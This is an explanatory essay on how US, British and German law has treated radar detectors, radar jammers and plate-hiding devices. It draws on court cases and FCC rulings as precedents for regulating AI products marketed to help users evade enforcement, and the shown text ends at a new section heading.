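# Radar Detectors and Other Anti-Enforcement Tools as Precedents for Regulating AI Built for Evasion

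## Tools that help people escape enforcement

Anti-enforcement tools are devices, programs or services that lower the chance that the authorities detect, identify or punish a rule-breaker. Drivers can use several of them to avoid speeding fines or tolls. A radar detector sounds an alarm when it picks up police speed radar, without affecting the measurement, while a jammer stops the radar from taking a correct reading. An app such as Waze shows where other drivers have just spotted a patrol car. A license-plate flipper turns or covers the plate so that a toll camera can't read it. American law treats these tools differently. Federal radio rules permit detectors and forbid jammers, Tennessee and Florida have made it a crime to own a flipper, and a warning passed from one driver to another raises questions of free speech. Lawmakers can draw on this record when deciding what to do about AI products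 sold for evasion.

The contest between drivers and police is almost as old as the car. In 1902, according to Reason's *Radar Love*, police in Westchester County, New York, hid inside three fake tree trunks a mile apart and timed passing cars by stopwatch and telephone. Police took up radar in the late 1940s, and by the fall of 1961 magazines advertised Radar Gard, a $39.95 dashboard detector. Plate-hiding devices are meant to defeat a later technology, cameras that read a plate and bill the owner. Carscoops' *California Cops Catch Jetta Driver With A Push-Button Plate Hider* (2026) reports that the California Highway Patrol filmed a Volkswagen Jetta with its rear plate hidden and then, a little further on, with the plate visible. Police say the driver admitted using the device to avoid express-lane and Bay Area bridge tolls. The base fine for driving with one is $250.

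### What each tool does to the evidence

To punish a violation, an enforcer needs a record of it and the violator's name. Anti-enforcement tools interfere in four ways: they warn the user, block the measurement, conceal the user's identity, or falsify the record.

Radar detectors and police-location apps warn drivers without interfering with police equipment. The driver slows down, the radar correctly measures the lower, legal speed, and the police get no evidence that the car was speeding a mile earlier. Waze relies on other people for its police warnings. As InsideEVs' *Can Waze Still Track The Police?* explains, a driver who sees a patrol car taps the screen, and an icon appears for everyone else on the same route. The app also covers fixed speed cameras. According to Google's *Get speed camera alerts*, every approaching driver gets an alert on the map, and those over the limit also get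 a spoken one. Google presents the feature as help in obeying speed limits. That description is self-serving but partly true, because a warning only protects a driver who then complies, at least on the stretch the police are watching. The other three functions don't require the user to comply.

A jammer prevents police radar from measuring a vehicle's speed correctly. According to *Speed-Measuring Device Operator Training* (2018), the radar manual from the US traffic-safety agency NHTSA, a jammed unit shows either no speed or one that is obviously wrong. The radar's audio tone may also become uneven, so officers can sometimes tell that a jammer is in use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio, described one such product in a ruling titled *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997). The Spirit II, made by Rocky Mountain Radar, received the police signal, altered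 it and sent it back to interfere with the radar.

Plate flippers and covers conceal a vehicle's identity. A camera still records a car, a time and a place, and may record the violation, but nobody can send the bill. This matters most where a camera has replaced the officer who would have pulled the car over. Toll agencies in Orange County lose about $120,000 a month to vehicles with obscured or missing plates, according to Streets For All, an advocacy group that sponsored a California bill on plate covers. The group's statement appears in *License plates* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of the bill.

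Some tools falsify a record instead of hiding it. A counterfeit plate shows the camera a readable number that belongs to someone else or to no one. A defeat device, which is hardware or software that disables a regulated product's controls, can let a vehicle that pollutes on the road pass inspection. These are probably the hardest cases for an enforcer, because a plausible false reading does not prompt a second look the way a blank one does. Legislators sometimes address concealment and falsification together. *Toll cheats face crackdown as lawmakers move to ban plate‑obscuring devices* (Antonelli, March 2026) describes a federal bill that would ban the sale of both products that obscure plates and fraudulent or altered plates.

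A product's label does not determine its function. TV Technology's *FCC Issues Fine Over Police Radar Jammer* reported that Rocky Mountain Radar later obtained FCC certification for devices by describing them as radar detectors, while also advertising them as radar "scramblers." The FCC looked at what the devices did to a radar gun and treated them as jammers. It also regulates genuine detectors, but for a reason unrelated to speeding. A notice in the Federal Register (2002) requires makers to have detectors certified because stray emissions from the receivers were disturbing satellite terminals.

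### How traffic radar works

Police radar sends out a microwave beam at a known frequency and picks up the echo from a moving car. If the car is approaching, the echo comes back at a higher frequency; if it is receding, at a lower one. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes a train whistle sound higher as the train comes closer. The shift happens twice, as Nave, in *Police RADAR*, sets out: once when the wave meets the moving car, and again when the moving car reflects it. For ordinary road speeds, Jendzurski and Paulter (2009), in *Calibration of Speed Enforcement Down-The-Road Radars*, give the total shift as

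Δf ≈ 2 · f₀ · v / c

where f₀ is the frequency sent, v is the car's speed toward the radar and c is the speed of light. The unit mixes the outgoing and returning signals, filters out everything except the difference between them, and converts that difference into miles per hour. For radar in the common K band, at 24.15 billion cycles per second, each mile per hour adds 72 cycles per second. A car doing 60 therefore produces a shift of about 4,320 cycles per second, a pitch that the officer can hear through a speaker. American police have more than 150,000 of these units, according to NIST's *Down-the-road (DTR) radar*, a page from the federal standards institute, and almost every US jurisdiction accepts their readings as evidence.

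A detector can pick up police radar before the radar can measure the car's speed, because the detector needs only the outgoing beam, while the radar needs the echo. The beam spreads as it travels, so it is 16 times weaker at 1,000 feet than at 250 feet. The echo weakens by roughly the same factor again on the way back, which makes it about 256 times weaker over the same comparison. A detector can therefore register the beam at a distance from which the radar gets no usable echo. The beam is also between 160 and 320 feet wide at 1,000 feet, depending on the model, so a detector may pick up radar aimed at another car. Taking a proper reading adds further delay. A single measurement takes a quarter to a third of a second, according to the specialist site CopRadar, and the unit often needs several. NHTSA also teaches officers to estimate the car's speed by eye, then listen for a clear tone, and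 only then rely on a steady number that matches the estimate. Turning down the radar's range "will not fool" detectors, in the manual's words, because that setting changes only the receiver's sensitivity. Officers can instead wait to transmit until the car is close, which leaves the driver almost no warning.

### The expected penalty

Economists describe what these tools do with a simple product:

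expected penalty = chance of being caught × fine

Suppose a speeder has a 10% chance of being caught and the fine is $200. The expected penalty is $20. A tool that cuts the chance to 4% lowers the expected penalty to $8, and the fine must rise to $500 to restore the original $20. In general, the fine should equal the harm done divided by the probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this rule to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

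Raising the fine is a clumsy response to a tool that only some people own. A speeder without the device still faces a 10% chance of being caught, so raising the fine from $200 to $500 increases that person's expected penalty from $20 to $50. The higher fine also makes the device more valuable, because it now saves its owner $30 per offense instead of $12. Fines are also limited by what offenders can pay. The state could raise the chance of detection again by putting more officers on the road, but that costs money. Banning the tool looks attractive by comparison, provided that the ban keeps it out of people's hands.

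In this form, the formula assumes that people care only about the average cost of an offense, but many would pay extra to avoid even a small risk of a large fine. It also treats all reductions in the chance of being caught as equivalent. A detector that cuts that chance from 10% to 4% may do so partly by getting drivers to slow down where police are working, which may well be where speeding is most dangerous. A jammer would produce the same reduction without slowing anyone down.

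### The legal terms

Almost every anti-enforcement tool is dual use, meaning it has lawful uses its seller can point to as well as unlawful ones. Much of the argument over bans is about how seriously to take the lawful uses. The Radar Gard advertisements of 1961 promised to prevent accidents "by making you more speed-conscious". Fifty years later, an *Orlando Sentinel* editorial said that detectors "serve one purpose", to let speeders slow down for the police and then speed up again. Reason quoted the editorial and disagreed, arguing that newer models make drivers more careful because they track the speed limit and warn of cameras. Jalopnik's *License Plate Flippers Let Drivers Get Past Cops And Tolls* notes that people use plate flippers at auto shows to switch between decorative plates. Streets For All, however, told California legislators that flippers and covers have no purpose except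 to hide a vehicle's identity. The auto-show use is real, but it gives drivers little reason to have a working flipper on public roads.

Legislators often handle dual use with a purpose test, which classifies a tool by what its design, marketing or main use shows it is for. The Hawaii State Legislature (2025) passed an act covering any material over a license plate that is "intended to alter or interfere with" the plate's visibility to police or traffic cameras. California's law goes further by covering a product that "obscures, or is intended to obscure" a plate, so a seller whose product hides plates cannot avoid the law by claiming a harmless aim. The FCC also considered purpose when it refused to let the Spirit II be sold. Its staff had concluded that a device intended to interfere with police radar could not qualify for certification.

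A possession offense makes it a crime to have an item, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone used it. Under Florida's 2025 law on plate-obscuring devices, according to a Florida Senate summary, buying or possessing such a device is a second-degree misdemeanor, making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanor, and using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest is a felony. Tennessee also punishes sellers more than buyers. Route Fifty's *‘License plate flippers’ help drivers evade police, tickets and tolls* (2024) gives the maximum penalty as six months in jail and a $500 fine for a buyer, and just under a year and $2,500 for a maker or seller. With a possession offense, police don't have to catch the plate as it flips, which the California officers managed to do with the Jetta. But a person who has the device can be guilty even if they have never dodged a toll.

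Secondary liability means legal responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else, such as a customer. It is different from a ban on selling. California's bill, which became law in October 2025 according to CalMatters' *AB 1085* (2025), raised the fine for selling a plate-hiding product from $250 to $1,000 per item. A shop pays this fine for its own sale, whatever the buyer does afterward, whereas secondary liability would make the shop responsible for the buyer's unpaid tolls.

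Gatekeepers are companies that control how people get a tool but don't make or use it themselves. The most familiar are app stores. Officials sometimes turn to gatekeepers when the sellers are too many or too small to pursue. Newsday reported that the New York politician Mark Levine had written to Meta, TikTok and Craigslist, urging them to ban sales of license-plate covers on their sites.

### Evasive AI and general-purpose AI

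Purpose-built evasive AI is an AI product that its maker designed or markets mainly to help users avoid detection or punishment by an enforcement body. The term excludes AI systems that resist their own developers and ordinary objects that defeat police AI, such as the sticker in Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025). A general-purpose model is an AI model made for many tasks, and it may be able to help with evasion even though nobody built it for that.

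Someone who wants to cheat on their taxes could subscribe to a service that advertises altered receipts good enough to pass the tax authority's checks, or ask an ordinary chatbot to alter the same receipts. If the chatbot complies, the help may be identical, but a purpose test covers only the service. The service's design and advertising both show what it is for, and closing it would do little harm to honest people. The chatbot also drafts letters and fixes computer code for people who have nothing to hide, and withdrawing it would take all of that away. Its supplier's realistic options are therefore to make the model refuse such requests and to close the accounts of people who keep making them.

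Gadgets such as plate flippers offer no close parallel to a general-purpose chatbot, which can also do ordinary tasks such as homework. General-purpose AI and AI built for evasion can also overlap in a single product. A small company can take a large provider's general-purpose model, add a few instructions and a web page, and sell the result as a way to beat inspectors. The small company is then selling AI built for evasion, and the large provider is a gatekeeper because it can cut off the company's access to the model.

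## Radar detectors: banning a device that only listens

A radar detector only listens, so a lawmaker who wants to ban it has to object to what the driver learns from it. American officials raised that objection almost as soon as detectors went on sale. By 1960 Mortronic Industries was marketing Radar Gard, a dashboard detector advertised as a safety aid. A rival, the Radar Sentry, sold 25,000 units in the six months to January 1962. By then, Chicago, Connecticut and the District of Columbia had banned such devices, according to Reason.

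Virginia followed in February. The General Assembly of Virginia's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (1962) made it a misdemeanor to drive a vehicle "equipped with" a device for detecting police radar, or to use one on the highway. The penalty was a fine of $25 to $100, up to ten days in jail, or both. A detector in the car was prima facie evidence, enough to convict unless the driver rebutted it, and prosecutors did not have to show that the device worked. Virginia later banned the sale of detectors as well.

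The main court challenges came between 1978 and 1982, after detectors such as the Fuzzbuster had become popular. Robert L. Pettit, a Washington lawyer, worked on three of them, in D.C., Virginia and Michigan, which helps explain why the same arguments recur.

### The case for a ban

The fullest judicial defense of a ban is the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' decision in *Smith v. District of Columbia* (1981). Police had found detectors in several drivers' cars, some mounted for use and others lying unused on the floor. A 1961 regulation prohibited selling or using any device "designed to detect or counteract police radar", or having one in a motor vehicle. The court upheld the convictions. In outline, it reasoned that speeding is dangerous, that police need radar to catch it, and that detectors let speeders avoid radar and have no other use. Because police can rarely prove that a driver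 used a detector, it concluded that the law has to forbid having one in the car.

The best evidence that police needed radar comes from Virginia. In *Bryant Radio Supply v. Slane* (1981), two electronics dealers, one dealer's owner and a sales clerk asked a federal court to strike down the state's ban. A Norfolk court had convicted the clerk of selling a detector. Chief Judge Turk relied on an affidavit from a state police captain, who reported that radar accounted for 115,195 of the 133,015 speeding arrests in Virginia between January 1 and August 11, 1979, or 87%. In the remaining cases, officers followed the car at a steady distance and read their own speedometer, a method the captain called "significantly less efficient". These figures show that Virginia relied heavily on radar, but not how many speeders escaped because they owned detectors. Neither Turk nor the D.C. judges cited an estimate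 of that number.

The claim that detectors have no honest use is more open to dispute. The D.C. judges wrote that detectors have "no utility other than aiding an illicit effort" to drive irresponsibly and avoid punishment. The drivers had suggested that they could also use detectors to check their own speed and collect evidence against a mistaken ticket. In Virginia, the dealer's owner likewise said he wanted to check the accuracy of police radar. This defense was weak for an ordinary detector, because its alarm shows that a radar beam was present but not what speed the officer's unit calculated.

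Radar Gard's old selling point, that a warning makes drivers slow down, is harder to dismiss because Virginia itself warns drivers about radar. Under the Code of Virginia's *Signs indicating legal rate of speed and measurement of speed by radar*, the state posts signs on major roads near its borders saying that police may measure speed electronically. These signs give drivers a reason to keep to the limit everywhere, since radar could be anywhere. But when a detector is silent, there is probably no radar nearby, so a driver who trusts it can speed up.

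That difference is the best reason for a ban, but it depends on how people with detectors drive, which the D.C. courts did not examine. No record survived of why the District's commissioners had adopted the rule, so the trial judge, James Washington, inferred their reasons. He wrote that they "must have assumed" that detector owners were more likely to speed and less likely to get caught. The appeals court adopted his reasoning without requiring proof of the assumption.

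Washington was more careful about possession. He conceded that banning possession regardless of intent does not directly stop anyone from detecting radar. He thought the rule necessary anyway, because drivers use detectors in secret and police find that use "nearly impossible to detect or prove". An officer who stops a car can see a detector on the dashboard but can't tell whether it was on a minute earlier. Washington compared the rule with bans on possessing drugs and weapons, which also exist to prevent use. He added that a ban on all possession would go too far, but that this one was acceptable because it was limited to motor vehicles.

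The comparison with weapons is strained. The appeals court admitted that detectors are not dangerous in themselves and relied instead on the danger of speeding. All the detectors had been in the passenger compartment, so the court did not decide whether the District could punish a driver with one in the trunk, or a company shipping a box of them through the city.

### Preemption, commerce and vagueness

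The challengers also argued that even a sensible ban was unconstitutional. Their first argument was preemption: federal law overrides state or local law when Congress intended it to, or when the two conflict. Congress had regulated radio in the Communications Act of 1934, and a detector is a radio receiver. The D.C. court replied that the act concerns communication, and that a driver with a detector is trying to avoid communicating with the police. It quoted a 1980 bulletin in which the FCC described jammers as unauthorized transmitters but said it had only limited jurisdiction over receivers. A detector was legal under federal radio rules because it only receives signals, and states and cities were free to ban it for the same reason.

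The challengers next argued that a ban burdened trade between states. Courts weigh such a burden against the local benefit and ask whether a milder law would work as well. The Virginia dealers said that the state had better ways to control speed, but Turk noted that they declined to list any. The Fourth Circuit affirmed Turk's decision in *Bryant Radio Supply Inc v. D M Slane* (1982) and observed that the dealers had filed no affidavits. The D.C. judges repeated a Michigan court's advice that out-of-state drivers "should simply leave their 'Fuzzbusters' behind".

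The vagueness claim also failed. The D.C. drivers warned that police might apply the regulation to binoculars or a CB radio, the two-way radio truckers used. The court said an ordinary person would understand the wording, and it declined to rule on binoculars because no one in the case had been convicted over them. Turk pointed out that the Virginia dealers had accurately described radar detectors in their own complaint, which made it hard to believe they couldn't tell what the law banned.

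The challengers lost on all three points in both places. These rulings establish only that a legislature may ban detectors. The judges gave lawmakers wide latitude on highway safety and did not find that a ban makes roads safer.

### How far possession can stand in for use

Virginia prosecutors had already had trouble proving their cases. In *Crenshaw v. Commonwealth* (1978), the Supreme Court of Virginia considered the convictions of four drivers for operating a vehicle "equipped with" a radar detector. Police had seen the detectors on the dashboard, but none was in use. The court interpreted "equipped with" to mean that the device was present and available for use.

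The court would let prosecutors infer this from the detector's presence, since the device has a single purpose, but only if drivers could rebut the inference with evidence, such as that the detector was disabled or locked in the trunk. Under Virginia's law, however, the state did not have to prove that the device was "in an operative condition". The justices thought this made the driver's evidence irrelevant and the inference impossible to rebut, which violated due process. They struck down the presumption and reversed the four convictions, but left the ban in place.

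The legislature had amended the law that same year. Under the new exception, quoted in the Fourth Circuit's opinion, a driver is not guilty if the detector "had no power source and was not readily accessible" to anyone in the vehicle. The exception requires both conditions, whereas the justices in *Crenshaw* had treated either a disabled device or an inaccessible one as a possible defense. Read literally, it does not protect a driver with an unplugged detector on the dashboard, or one with a detector in the trunk that still has its battery in. The court declined to say whether the amendment fixed the problem.

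D.C.'s rule avoids this difficulty because it makes possession in the car the offense. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals drew this contrast with *Crenshaw* when it rejected the drivers' claim that the regulation presumed use from possession.

Virginia's other exception protects ordinary radios. The 1962 act exempted receivers of any frequency "lawfully licensed by any State or federal agency". Read literally, that might have exempted radar detectors too, because the FCC licenses police radar. By 1980 the exception covered only receivers "utilized for lawful purposes", which closed the apparent loophole without outlawing car radios. Turk quoted the newer wording in *Bryant* but did not say what else might count as a lawful purpose.

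### Michigan's three objections

In December 1976 a police officer in Troy, Michigan, stopped Daniel Gilbert and noticed a radar detector in his car. Michigan had no law against detectors, so prosecutors charged him under a 1929 statute that made it a crime to equip a vehicle, without a permit, with a "radio receiving set" able to pick up police frequencies. The state's appeals court agreed that the statute covered detectors but applied its reading only to future cases. The Supreme Court of Michigan rejected that reading six to one in *People v. Gilbert* (1982). Justice Levin's majority opinion gives three reasons.

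The first concerns old laws and new technology. In 1929 "radio receiving set" meant an ordinary radio. Police did not use radar against speeders until after the Second World War, so the legislators could not have had detectors in mind. They were worried about criminals listening to police dispatches. Levin quoted a story from a 1938 book about a Chicago burglar who tuned an apartment's radio to the police frequency, heard officers being sent to the address, wrote a thank-you note and left. An armed criminal who overhears a dispatch might also ambush the officers, while a driver who picks up radar learns only that police are measuring speeds nearby.

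Levin wrote that courts may apply an old statute to a new device if the technology serves a purpose that the legislature clearly meant to encourage or discourage. But in this case, radar had raised a new policy question that the legislature had never considered: how far drivers may protect themselves against electronic measurement.

The second reason is that the penalty was disproportionate. Michigan treated speeding as a civil infraction with a maximum fine of $100, while the radio statute carried up to a year in jail, a $500 fine, or both, along with a criminal record. Levin reasoned that a possession offense gets its seriousness from the wrong it may lead to. Because some people who have the means to commit an offense never commit it, he argued, the law should not punish having the means more than the offense itself. He noted that Virginia followed this principle. Its fine for a detector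 was then $25 to $100, and its maximum fine for speeding was $100.

Levin's principle is about blame, and a person who owns a detector and never speeds has done nothing that deserves a year in jail, even if the threat might deter other drivers. Someone concerned mainly with deterrence could object that a heavy penalty for owning a detector might make up for the speeding fines it helps drivers escape.

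The third reason is surveillance. If "radio receiving set" covered anything in a car that picks up police signals, it would also cover a device that detects whether the police are listening to conversations inside the car or have hidden a transmitter on it. Its owner might be breaking no law and might fear that officers were interested in their politics. Levin called police surveillance a "serious business" and thought the legislature should decide when people may guard against it.

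A legislature can meet all of these objections by naming radar detectors in a new statute and setting a modest fine, which is close to what Virginia had done. Levin accepted that a ban might be good policy and that many people would support one limited to detectors, but he argued that judges shouldn't create it out of a law about something else.

Justice Williams dissented, noting that the word "radar" comes from "radio detection and ranging" and that a detector receives radio waves just as a conventional radio does. Federal regulators had assigned the frequency, 10,525 megahertz, for police purposes. He concluded that the statute's plain meaning covered detectors, even though they produce an alarm instead of a voice. He also read the law's purpose more broadly than Levin did, as stopping private motorists from monitoring the police. Yet he too would have dismissed the charge against Gilbert,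 because an ordinary person might not have realized that the law covered detectors. The majority thought this contradicted his reading, since people should not have needed a court to explain a meaning plain enough to settle the case.

Michigan's legislature later wrote this result into law, in a bill mainly about amateur radio licenses. According to the Michigan House Legislative Analysis Section's *Police Monitors in Motor Vehicles* (1990), the bill would mean that the police-radio rules could not be read as restricting radar detectors, consistent with *Gilbert*. As amended, the Michigan Penal Code's *Equipping vehicle with radio able to receive signals* (1931) applies to recent felons and to people who carry police-band receivers while committing certain crimes, and it still expressly exempts the use of radar detectors.

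### Why most states allow them

Michigan's experience suggests one reason that detectors are legal in most of the United States. Drivers may own a device unless a law forbids it, and existing police-radio laws did not fit detectors well. Two New York courts, in 1976 and 1978, had also refused to apply a nearly identical statute to detectors. Legislators who wanted a ban therefore had to pass one openly, and it would annoy a growing number of people. The Truth About Cars' *Cruising Under The Radar* (2016) puts the detector business at $400 million by the mid-1980s.

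Some legislators were also wary of radar itself. The Mississippi Code's *Use of radar speed detection equipment; authorization and limitations* (2020) reserves speed radar for the state highway patrol, with exceptions such as campus police and the police of towns with at least 2,000 people. The popularity of detectors and distrust of speed traps probably both worked against bans, although nobody has shown how much each mattered from state to state.

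Connecticut reversed its ban. Its commissioner of motor vehicles had prohibited drivers from installing or operating radar detectors, and a state court upheld the rule in 1980. In 1992 the legislature took away the commissioner's power to ban them. According to the Connecticut General Statutes' *Authority to make regulations and certify or limit the use of devices* (2023), the commissioner may limit car accessories for safety but "may not limit or prohibit" having, installing or using a radar detector. In *State v. Baran* (1993), the Connecticut Court of Appeals still upheld a driver's conviction under the old rule. The Connecticut Administrative Code's *Radar Detecting Devices* now lists that rule as repealed.

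By 2010 only Virginia and the District of Columbia still banned detectors in private cars. (A separate federal rule bans them in commercial trucks.) That February, Delegate Joe May, a Republican who chaired the House Transportation Committee, got a repeal bill through his committee by 11 votes to 8. The Washington Times (2010) reported that no earlier repeal bill had advanced so far. May argued that detectors made drivers slow down and that the ban hurt tourism, since someone driving from Maine to Florida had to worry about a detector only in Virginia.

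Charles Carrico, a delegate and former state trooper, answered with a story from the early 1990s. He had pulled alongside three cars doing more than 80 mph and switched on his radar. A driver with a detector braked hard, and the three cars crashed. The story illustrates a real hazard, but it is one incident, and drivers also brake suddenly when they see a patrol car or speed camera. Insurers, the state police and the sheriffs' association opposed the bill too.

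Opponents of repeal also warned that it would help drug runners on Interstate 95 and cost the state revenue from traffic tickets, according to The Washington Examiner's *Fans of Va. radar detector ban blast proposed repeal*. The revenue argument is hard to reconcile with the safety argument. If the aim is to slow traffic, a driver who slows down and gets no ticket is at least a partial success. An editorial in The Washington Times (2010) made this point by comparing a detector to an oncoming driver who flashes their headlights to warn of a speed trap.

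The House voted the bill down 47 to 51 on February 10 and 38 to 61 the next day, according to LegiScan's *Radar detectors; use thereof considered traffic infraction* (2010). Democratic delegates tried again with a bill that would have legalized detectors everywhere except in commercial vehicles, but it died in the same committee in February 2024, according to LegiScan's *Radar detectors; use and sale of devices to detect radar, etc* (2024).

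Virginia's ban was still in force in July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Radar detectors; demerit points not to be awarded* prohibits driving with a detector, using one on the highway, and selling one in the state. It covers laser as well as radar, and it applies equally to devices that interfere with a measurement and devices that only detect one. The statute still contains the sentence that troubled the court in *Crenshaw*, along with the 1978 exception.

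The penalties have become milder, however. Under the version of the law at issue in *Crenshaw*, a driver risked jail and lost the detector to the state. By 1980 the offense was a traffic infraction. Today a violation adds no demerit points to a driver's record, and police must return the device once they no longer need it as evidence. D.C. also kept its ban, with a fine of up to $300 under the D.C. Municipal Regulations.

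### Britain and Germany

For years, British authorities used an old radio law against detectors, as Michigan's prosecutors had tried to do. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 1949 required a license for radio apparatus. In *Invicta Plastics Limited v Clare* (1976), the court held that a company advertising detectors had committed incitement by encouraging its customers to use unlicensed equipment. As late as December 1997, a Home Office minister told Parliament that unlicensed use was an offense and that police had prosecuted drivers successfully (Hansard, 1997).

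This approach had weaknesses. The government explained in Hansard (1995) that ministers could not use a related 1967 act to stop the sale of detectors, because that act dealt with equipment capable of causing interference and most detectors only receive. LCCSA's *Invicta Plastics Ltd v Clare* (1975) notes that regulations made in 1989, which exempted receivers from licensing, also appeared to undercut the earlier ruling.

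Prosecutors had also relied on a part of the 1949 act that forbade people to use radio equipment to obtain information about messages not meant for them. They lost this remaining basis for prosecutions in January 1998, when Lord Justice Simon Brown and Mr Justice Mance held in *Regina v Knightsbridge Crown Court ex parte Foot* that a radar beam is not a message. Police aim the beam at a car and read what bounces back, so nobody is sending anything "of meaning to another person".

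The D.C. court had made much the same observation about radar 17 years earlier, but there it meant that a federal communications law did not displace a local ban on detectors. Britain had only a communications law and no such ban, so once that law no longer applied, drivers were free to use detectors. This seems to have surprised ministers, one of whom admitted that successive governments had believed detectors were illegal (Hansard, 2002).

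In Hansard (1998), the Home Office minister Paul Boateng said that government tests had found radar detectors largely unreliable, and that they often gave the alarm after the police had already measured the car's speed. Officials were considering a new ban anyway, because drivers who trusted their detectors were likely to speed. On this reasoning, a detector that doesn't work can be as harmful as one that does. The Road Safety Act 2006 allowed ministers to prohibit detectors in vehicles, but they have never done so, and detectors remain legal in Britain.

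Section 23 of Germany's road traffic regulations forbids drivers to operate a device intended to reveal or disrupt traffic enforcement, or to carry one ready for use. A 2020 amendment covers phones and navigation systems, which have many other functions. A driver may have a phone switched on in the car but may not use an app on it to warn of speed cameras. This spares people who carry a phone for ordinary reasons, but police have to show that the warning function was in use, the same difficulty that led D.C. to ban possession.

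## Jammers, hidden license plates and software that deceives inspectors

American law is harsher on jammers than on detectors, and federal law forbids radar jammers even in the states that allow detectors, because two arguments for allowing detectors don't apply to jammers. The best argument is that warned drivers slow down, at least for a while, but a driver with a working jammer can keep doing 90. The other is Justice Levin's worry about stopping people from finding out that the police are watching them, but a driver learns nothing by jamming.

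The federal ban is part of communications law, not traffic law. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere willfully or maliciously with licensed or authorized radio communications, which include police radar. The same section would protect a taxi company's dispatch radio. Laser jammers fall outside the FCC's rules, because those rules define radio energy as anything up to 3 trillion cycles per second, and the infrared laser guns that many police forces use alongside radar operate at around 330 trillion. Each state therefore decides whether to forbid laser jammers, and Virginia does.

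### What "generate" means

Rocky Mountain Radar advertised that its Spirit II jammer made a car "electronically invisible" to every radar band the police used, by blending the radar signal with white noise and confusing the computer in the radar gun. In February 1997 the FCC ordered the company to stop selling it. The company complied but appealed, first to the full Commission and then to the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit. Judge McKay ruled against the company in 1998 in *Rocky Mountain Radar, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

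After such advertising, the company could hardly deny what the Spirit II was for, so it argued that the device was not an "intentional radiator". FCC rules define that as a device that intentionally generates and emits radio energy, and they require approval before anyone sells one. The Spirit II did nothing until a police beam struck it, and the company said it then merely reflected the beam. Since reflecting is not generating, the company argued, the device needed no approval and the FCC had no authority over it.

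The company's own experts undermined this. One laboratory reported no radio emissions, but it had tested the device without a radar gun, so there was nothing to jam. A second consultant found no part that generated radio energy, but said the device's mixer would have no purpose unless microwaves were coming in. A third wrote that the Spirit II mixed the incoming signal with noise or a "chirp" and transmitted the combination. Noise added to the echo can create extra frequency shifts, and the radar unit may not be able to identify which one comes from the car.

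The FCC replied that the Spirit II used the police beam as its source of energy, altered it to make a different signal, and sent that signal out. The original source of the energy, it argued, did not matter. McKay found this consistent with the ordinary meaning of "generate", which can include propagating something, and with the purpose of a law about interference. He also deferred to the agency, because courts then accepted an agency's reading of its own rule unless it was plainly wrong. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court told judges to examine the rule more closely themselves before deferring. The FCC would probably still win, because the Spirit II, unlike a mirror, sent back a different signal from the one it received.

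Once the Spirit II counted as an intentional radiator, the company had no way to sell it legally. The FCC routinely approves other intentional radiators, such as garage-door openers, but its rules let them operate only if they cause no harmful interference, and the Spirit II was built to interfere with radar. The FCC didn't need a rule that named radar jammers, because no product built to interfere could meet its general approval requirement.

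Rocky Mountain Radar also argued that each state should decide whether to allow the Spirit II, as American law lets states do with detectors. The FCC rejected this along with the company's other arguments. The company won one point in court. The FCC had claimed that nobody could challenge its order until the company resumed sales and the FCC fined it. McKay disagreed, because the company would have had to either give up its product for good or risk a penalty to get a hearing.

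### A jammer that may not work

In 2005 the FCC learned that the company had two new models, the S201, a jammer, and the C450, a combined detector and jammer. The company had passed off the C450 as a plain detector to get it certified. In 2007 the agency fined the company $25,000 in its forfeiture order *Rocky Mountain Radar*. The base amount was $14,000, and the FCC added $11,000 because it considered the violations intentional, according to TV Technology. The company refused to pay and sued the FCC.

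The dispute ended with the Fifth Circuit's *Radar Solutions, Ltd. v. The United States Federal Communications Commission* (2010). The company's best evidence was an FCC test in which a police radar gun was aimed at a moving car fitted with a jammer. The company argued that the gun read the speed correctly, so the device did not interfere with radar and could not be an intentional radiator. The judges upheld the fine because the company's founder had admitted that the jammers took in a radar signal, mixed it with an audio tone and sent the mixture back. They held that a device that works this way is an intentional radiator even if it fails to fool the radar. They answered the old objection that the energy came from the police by comparing the jammer to mountains, which "generate" more heat than plains even though the heat comes from the sun.

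A seller therefore can't escape the rule by showing that the product doesn't work. That seems sensible, because buyers who trust a bad jammer will speed anyway. British ministers similarly feared that drivers would trust unreliable detectors. But the FCC's laboratory had found that both models could interfere with radar, as the FCC (2007) told Gain Saver, a California retailer that was selling them. The Fifth Circuit's ruling carries limited weight in later cases, because the court chose not to publish it as precedent.

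The FCC warned Gain Saver that it could be fined up to $11,000 for each violation or each day of a continuing one. Such fines were rare. Marcus Spectrum's blog post *Enforcement Bureau Jammer Initiative* reviewed 68 actions against jammers that the FCC had listed since October 2004 and found fines or proposed fines against only two companies, Rocky Mountain Radar and Phonejammer.com. The FCC took 698 days to move from its first citation of Phonejammer.com to a proposed fine.

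A ban on detectors doesn't necessarily cover jammers. FMCSA, the federal trucking regulator, enforces a ban on detectors in commercial trucks. Its *Do electronic devices which are advertised as radar jammers meet the definition* (1997) counts a jammer as a detector if the device senses the police signal before interfering with it. A jammer that only reflects the signal or transmits constantly is not a detector, because it detects nothing. If Rocky Mountain Radar had been right that the Spirit II only reflected the signal, neither this rule nor the FCC's would have covered the device.

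### Emission limits that ignore purpose

The stray emissions that the FCC regulates come from the radar detector's oscillator, which produces a radio signal for the device's internal use. Some of that signal leaks out, and police in some states carry receivers that pick it up and reveal the detector. Manufacturers began using higher frequencies, both to detect radar better and to make the detectors harder for police to find. This moved the leak into a band used by small satellite dishes, which shops and gas stations rely on for tasks such as verifying credit cards.

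The FCC's *First Report and Order* (2002) limited emissions in that band to 500 microvolts per meter, measured three meters from the detector. Several detectors in the FCC's laboratory had produced between 33,000 and 231,000, or 66 to 462 times the limit. The manufacturer Whistler warned that any serious reduction would cripple the industry, but manufacturers had already drawn up a plan to meet the same limit in the satellite band by June 2003. The FCC gave them less time, requiring every detector on sale to comply within 60 days of the rule's publication.

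When the FCC explained the interference, it noted that detectors had been built to hide from the police. A regulator concerned about evasion might have objected, but the FCC did not act on that purpose. It expected manufacturers to move the oscillators to another frequency, whether or not the police could then find the detectors. A detector that met the emission limit could be sold no matter how its buyers drove. The Spirit II would have been illegal even if it had met every emission limit, because its maker intended it to interfere.

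### The same device in authorized hands

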